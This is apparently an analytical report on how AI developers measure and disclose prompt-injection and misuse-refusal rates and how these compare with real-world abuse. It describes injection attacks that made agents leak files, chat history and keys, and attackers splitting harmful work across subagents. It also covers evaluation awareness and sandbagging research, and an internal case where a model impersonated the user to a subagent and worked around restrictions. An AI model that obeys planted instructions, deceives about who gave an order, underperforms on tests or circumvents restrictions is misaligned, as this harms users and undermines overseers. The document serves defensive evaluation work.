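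A pass mark for agents would be a limit such as a maximum injection rate or a minimum refusal rate, with a commitment to delay any model that missed it. OpenAI's account of Astra's injection results contains no such limit. OpenAI also mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation that models must pass before its own staff can use them widely, but its launch overview gives no score for that either. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its second tier for harmful manipulation, and it released Fable 5.1 with the result for that tier marked inconclusive.

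Developers have a reasonable case for avoiding a fixed release threshold. If Anthropic had promised in July never to release a model with an IPI rate above 3%, Opus 5 would have passed at 2.0% then but failed at 4.8% by September, because Gray Swan had changed the attacks. A fixed threshold would also give developers a reason to choose an easy benchmark and train for it.

A relative rule would hold up better. A developer could commit to releasing no model that does worse than its predecessor against the same attacker in the same settings. The rule would have to specify those settings. In Anthropic's July browser test, Mythos 5 was five times as easy to hijack as Mythos Preview without safeguards, yet no attack succeeded against it in auto mode. It would therefore have failed the rule if tested without safeguards but passed if tested in auto mode. Both results are useful, since customers who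 build their own agents may not have auto mode.

### How much more could developers disclose?

Fuller disclosure matters mainly because a company choosing an agent needs to know how it performs on the surface and with the safeguards the company will use. A percentage can show this only if the developer also reports the number of scenarios, the attempts allowed, the protections running and the attacker's previous experience with the model. Anthropic gives most of these details for injection. OpenAI gives a fair amount of this detail for the IPI benchmark, but little beyond the average for its internal test.

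Developers have some sound reasons to withhold details. California's act lets developers remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify what they removed. Publishing attack texts would help criminals and spoil the test, because later models might train on them. Publishing results also carries the risk that readers will mistake a stress test for a forecast, and OpenAI repeatedly warns that its hardest tests don't reflect ordinary use.

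Openness can also hurt a developer's business, because as long as developers choose their own tests, the one that uses the strongest attacker will look the worst. Anthropic published a 90.93% attack success rate for Opus 5 in one coding test, while OpenAI's most prominent injection figure for Astra is 99.79% resistance. Someone comparing only those two numbers would conclude that OpenAI's model was far safer, although Opus 5 did better on the one benchmark they share.

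None of this justifies leaving out the number of scenarios or the state of the safeguards, which are of no use to an attacker. Results for each scenario are riskier to publish, because they could show criminals where a model is weakest. Developers could avoid that risk by publishing how the successes were spread across scenarios without naming the scenarios, for example by stating that four of 37 accounted for nearly all the successes.

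## What use after release shows about the tests

Even if a developer disclosed all of this, a buyer would still need to know whether the percentages hold outside the test. Evidence from real use is patchy. Outsiders don't know how many people try to misuse agents or how often agents read planted instructions. But developers describe some of the abuse they catch, researchers have searched the web for planted instructions, and criminals have hijacked real AI systems.

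### Malicious users who got through

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described criminals who used AI to profile victims from stolen data, run a shop for stolen payment cards, power a romance-scam chatbot and create false identities. The espionage campaign that the company disclosed that November relied much more on agents. According to AI Magazine (2026), Claude Code carried out complex hacking tasks itself instead of just advising the hackers.

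Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used agents to test its malware against security products and rework it until the products no longer detected it. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic says that even a year earlier, attacks like these would have required many skilled operators.

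In these accounts, Anthropic describes what the attackers achieved but not how many of their requests Claude refused, so we can only infer why refusal didn't stop them. Much of the reason is probably that the attackers' harmful work was split into innocent-looking steps. In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, a lead agent split the work among many subagents running in parallel, so the attackers no longer had to split it by hand. A subagent that receives only one piece has little reason to refuse it.

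Stolen API keys also helped attackers. These codes identify paying customers to the developer's servers, so the attackers' traffic seemed to come from the keys' rightful owners. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on keys stolen from other customers, and affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

A stolen key undermines any safeguard that depends on knowing who the customer is, though it doesn't make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise. Someone who stole an approved organisation's key would presumably also get the relaxed safeguards granted to that organisation. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

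### From banned accounts to refusal rates

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. The malware prompts in the Claude Code test therefore cover something that abusers want. But Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by how they coordinate the work rather than by their technical skill. A test that sends one prompt at a time can't measure that coordination.

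The bans can't show whether a 90% refusal rate holds in real use, because nobody has published how many people tried to misuse Claude. Someone who gave up after Claude refused a few requests is unlikely to appear in a case study. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, while more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. If abuse fell after a developer made its model stricter, the attackers might have moved elsewhere.

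This also makes the most encouraging finding in the September report hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). It points to the models' cyber safeguards, which may well be the reason. However, Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview only in April 2026, well into the period the report covers, and it limits access to Mythos models. Its count also leaves out any attackers it failed to notice.

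### Planted instructions on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common indirect prompt injection is by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases. Among the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

Site operators had put 80.6% of these injections on their own sites, and most of the injections weren't attempts to steal from users. Across the full collection, which also included results from two services that scan internet-connected servers, common aims were to protect a site's content from AI systems, identify bots and improve someone's reputation. Only 220 of the injections in the crawl (1.8%) came from comments and similar user contributions, the channel a stranger would use to plant an instruction in a product review. The most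 common template asked the model for random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested how well such injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise a web page. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The way a harness prepares a page for the model may therefore substantially affect how often injections succeed.

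One page in 124,000 is probably an underestimate even for this crawl, because a keyword search finds only familiar wording, which a careful attacker would avoid. The figure also excludes email and private documents. Attackers also try to place their text where agents with something worth stealing will read it, rather than at random.

Google ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the company used a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, including blogs and forums but not social media. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, most of the injections were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search rankings, though some tried to steal data or destroy files. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but such a rise from a very small base would still leave them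 rare. Both studies used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found prompt injections in its monitoring data. One was designed to get an advert past an AI reviewer, so its target was a company's automated checking system rather than a person using a browser agent.

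Khodayari et al. and Google both counted planted instructions. Neither counted how many agents obeyed those instructions while working for real users, so neither study provides a real-world success rate to compare with the rates in system cards.

### Demonstrations and real victims

Researchers have hijacked released agents several times in demonstrations, using accounts and pages they controlled. In January 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker. The researcher wunderwuzzi also demonstrated an attack on Claude Code's auto mode.

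Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes another attack, against Mozilla Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents use the web. The user only asked for a summary of a page, but the page contained planted instructions for the agent to hand over the conversation history.

Demonstrations like these show that a released product had a weakness, but not that a criminal ever exploited it or how often an attempt would work.

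Anthropic's September report describes attacks on real victims. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which then revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and others, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. Separately, several attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from companies that resell access to AI models through LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different providers.

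The victims in these cases were businesses whose automated systems held valuable keys, whereas most published tests involve an agent doing a task for a user. Anthropic's account also doesn't identify the model that followed the planted instructions or the safeguards around it. The attacks show that criminals now use prompt injection but can't confirm or refute any particular model's published rate.

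### Low rates and successful attacks

An agent with a low attack success rate in testing can still be hijacked many times in use. Suppose a popular agent encounters 100,000 planted instructions in a month and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the developer could accurately report 99.9% resistance. The expected number of successful attacks that month is 100,000 × 0.001, or 100. If the encounters were independent, the total would usually be between 80 and 120.

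The figure of 100,000 injections in this example is invented. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, agents browsing at random would have to read about 12.4 billion pages to encounter that many, and most of the injections would be harmless. An attacker could reach that number much faster by emailing planted instructions directly to people.

A pre-release test could easily miss an attack success rate of 0.1%. Even though no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on in Anthropic's September browser test, the true rate could have been that high.

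A researcher demonstrating an attack, by contrast, needs only one success and can choose where to look for it. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, it would take about 690 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. But if the 0.1% were an average over 37 scenarios, and attempts never succeeded in 36 of them, the rate in the remaining scenario would be 3.7%. A researcher who concentrated on that scenario would need only about 19 attempts.

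The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. Suppose one attack text in a thousand always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but the attempts are no longer independent. An attacker who sends a single text to 100,000 agents will almost always hijack none of them, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hijacking them all.

Finally, someone demonstrating an attack targets the whole product, including its file access, its network rules and any feature added since the last test. Most tests in system cards measure whether the model follows a planted instruction in an environment the testers built. A permission that no test scenario included can make the product vulnerable, even if the model performs exactly as described in its system card.

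### Do models recognise the tests?

Test results could also be misleading if models notice they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. A model may mention this awareness in its reasoning, or it may show up only in the model's internal calculations.

For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic looked for both stated and unstated awareness of being tested. In its automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, Mythos 5.1 speculated about being in a test roughly as much as earlier models did. Analysis of the model's internals also found awareness that it didn't put into words. Anthropic also checked training for reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long agentic coding episodes contained such reasoning. By the end of training, the rate was about 5% in alignment-related tasks.

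cheema describes the method behind the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is linked to a specific choice the model made. The share of transcripts with such a score was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so it has risen across recent models. cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common the awareness is.

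The closest evidence for GPT-6 Astra comes from Apollo Research, which found that the model often detected that it was being tested. Those tests were for deception, not malicious use or prompt injection.

None of these measurements reports the misuse and prompt-injection tests separately. Anthropic's audit includes attempted misuse, but the company pools the awareness scores across all scenario types. The agentic safety chapter of the Fable 5.1 card gives refusal and injection rates but no awareness figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of harmful computer-use tasks partly because it recognised the sandbox. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

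It is also unclear which way awareness of being tested would shift the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If awareness affected refusals in the same way, Fable 5.2 would look safer in a recognisable test than in use.

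Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

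These findings conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's extra line also hinted at what the test was measuring. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, reports a similar result from Google DeepMind. When Gemini recognised a scenario as artificial, its behaviour depended on the purpose it inferred, and it acted less ethically if it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game.

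A refusal test could therefore overstate or understate how often a model would refuse real requests. A model that suspects a safety test might refuse to compile a dossier it would compile for a real customer, while one that thinks it is doing a skills exercise might comply because it assumes the neighbour in the dossier doesn't exist.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to interpret in injection tests. A model that suspects an injection test has often already spotted the planted instruction, as it should in real use. The result is misleading only if something else revealed the test, such as an online shop with no other customers. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its audit's sandboxes can reveal a test in this way.

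The worry with capability tests is that models may deliberately underperform. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites work on OpenAI's Astra as evidence that models adjust their performance to what a test appears to measure and show less ability on tests focused on safety.

Developers could apply Hsu and Arnesen's method to their existing tests by giving a model the same harmful tasks and planted instructions with no stated purpose, with the true purpose and with a false one. If the refusal and injection success rates barely changed, evaluation awareness would be a much smaller worry for these tests.

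### Realistic tests and monitoring after release

Developers can reduce the gap between tests and use by making the tests more realistic and monitoring their products. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. Anthropic starts audit sessions from real internal work only sparingly, because one model's transcript looks unnatural to another model.

Brazilek and Ornament instead suggest making real use look more like a test, so that a model can never be sure it is unobserved. That might restrain a model inclined to misbehave, but it would help much less with an honest agent that mistakes a stranger's instruction for its user's.

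Monitoring can catch behaviour too rare for a test to find. When Anthropic reviewed its internal traffic, it found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A behaviour that occurred in exactly 0.01% of runs would have only about an 11% chance of appearing at least once in the 1,220 runs of the Claude Code test.

One of these internal cases resembled a prompt injection, although no outsider was involved. A subagent refused to post a code review because the order came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with a message in which it posed as the user and falsely said that the user had written the review. Auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic lists multi-agent work among the areas its audit covers less well, so the tests could easily have missed this behavior, which monitoring found.

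Anthropic has also begun to publish such findings between system cards. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction on data. No malicious user or planted instruction caused these actions, but the same kind of reporting would work for prompt injections.

Monitoring's main weakness is that it often detects harm only after the harm has started. ShinyHunters affiliates had about three weeks with one stolen key, and nobody can recall emails that an agent has already forwarded. Still, early detection can limit the damage. In the example of one text that works on all 100,000 agents, a developer that noticed and blocked it after the first 1,000 would protect the other 99%. Developers can also use what they learn to improve their safeguards, as Anthropic did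 when it updated its classifiers and probes after studying the 832 banned accounts.

Monitoring could also help estimate how often agents encounter planted instructions, a rate that was invented for the volume example. Anthropic already runs prompt injection probes in many of its products, so it can presumably count how often they flag something. If it published that count and the share of flags that staff had confirmed were real attacks, customers could estimate the rate. They could then use the attack success rate in a system card to estimate roughly how many successful attacks to expect.
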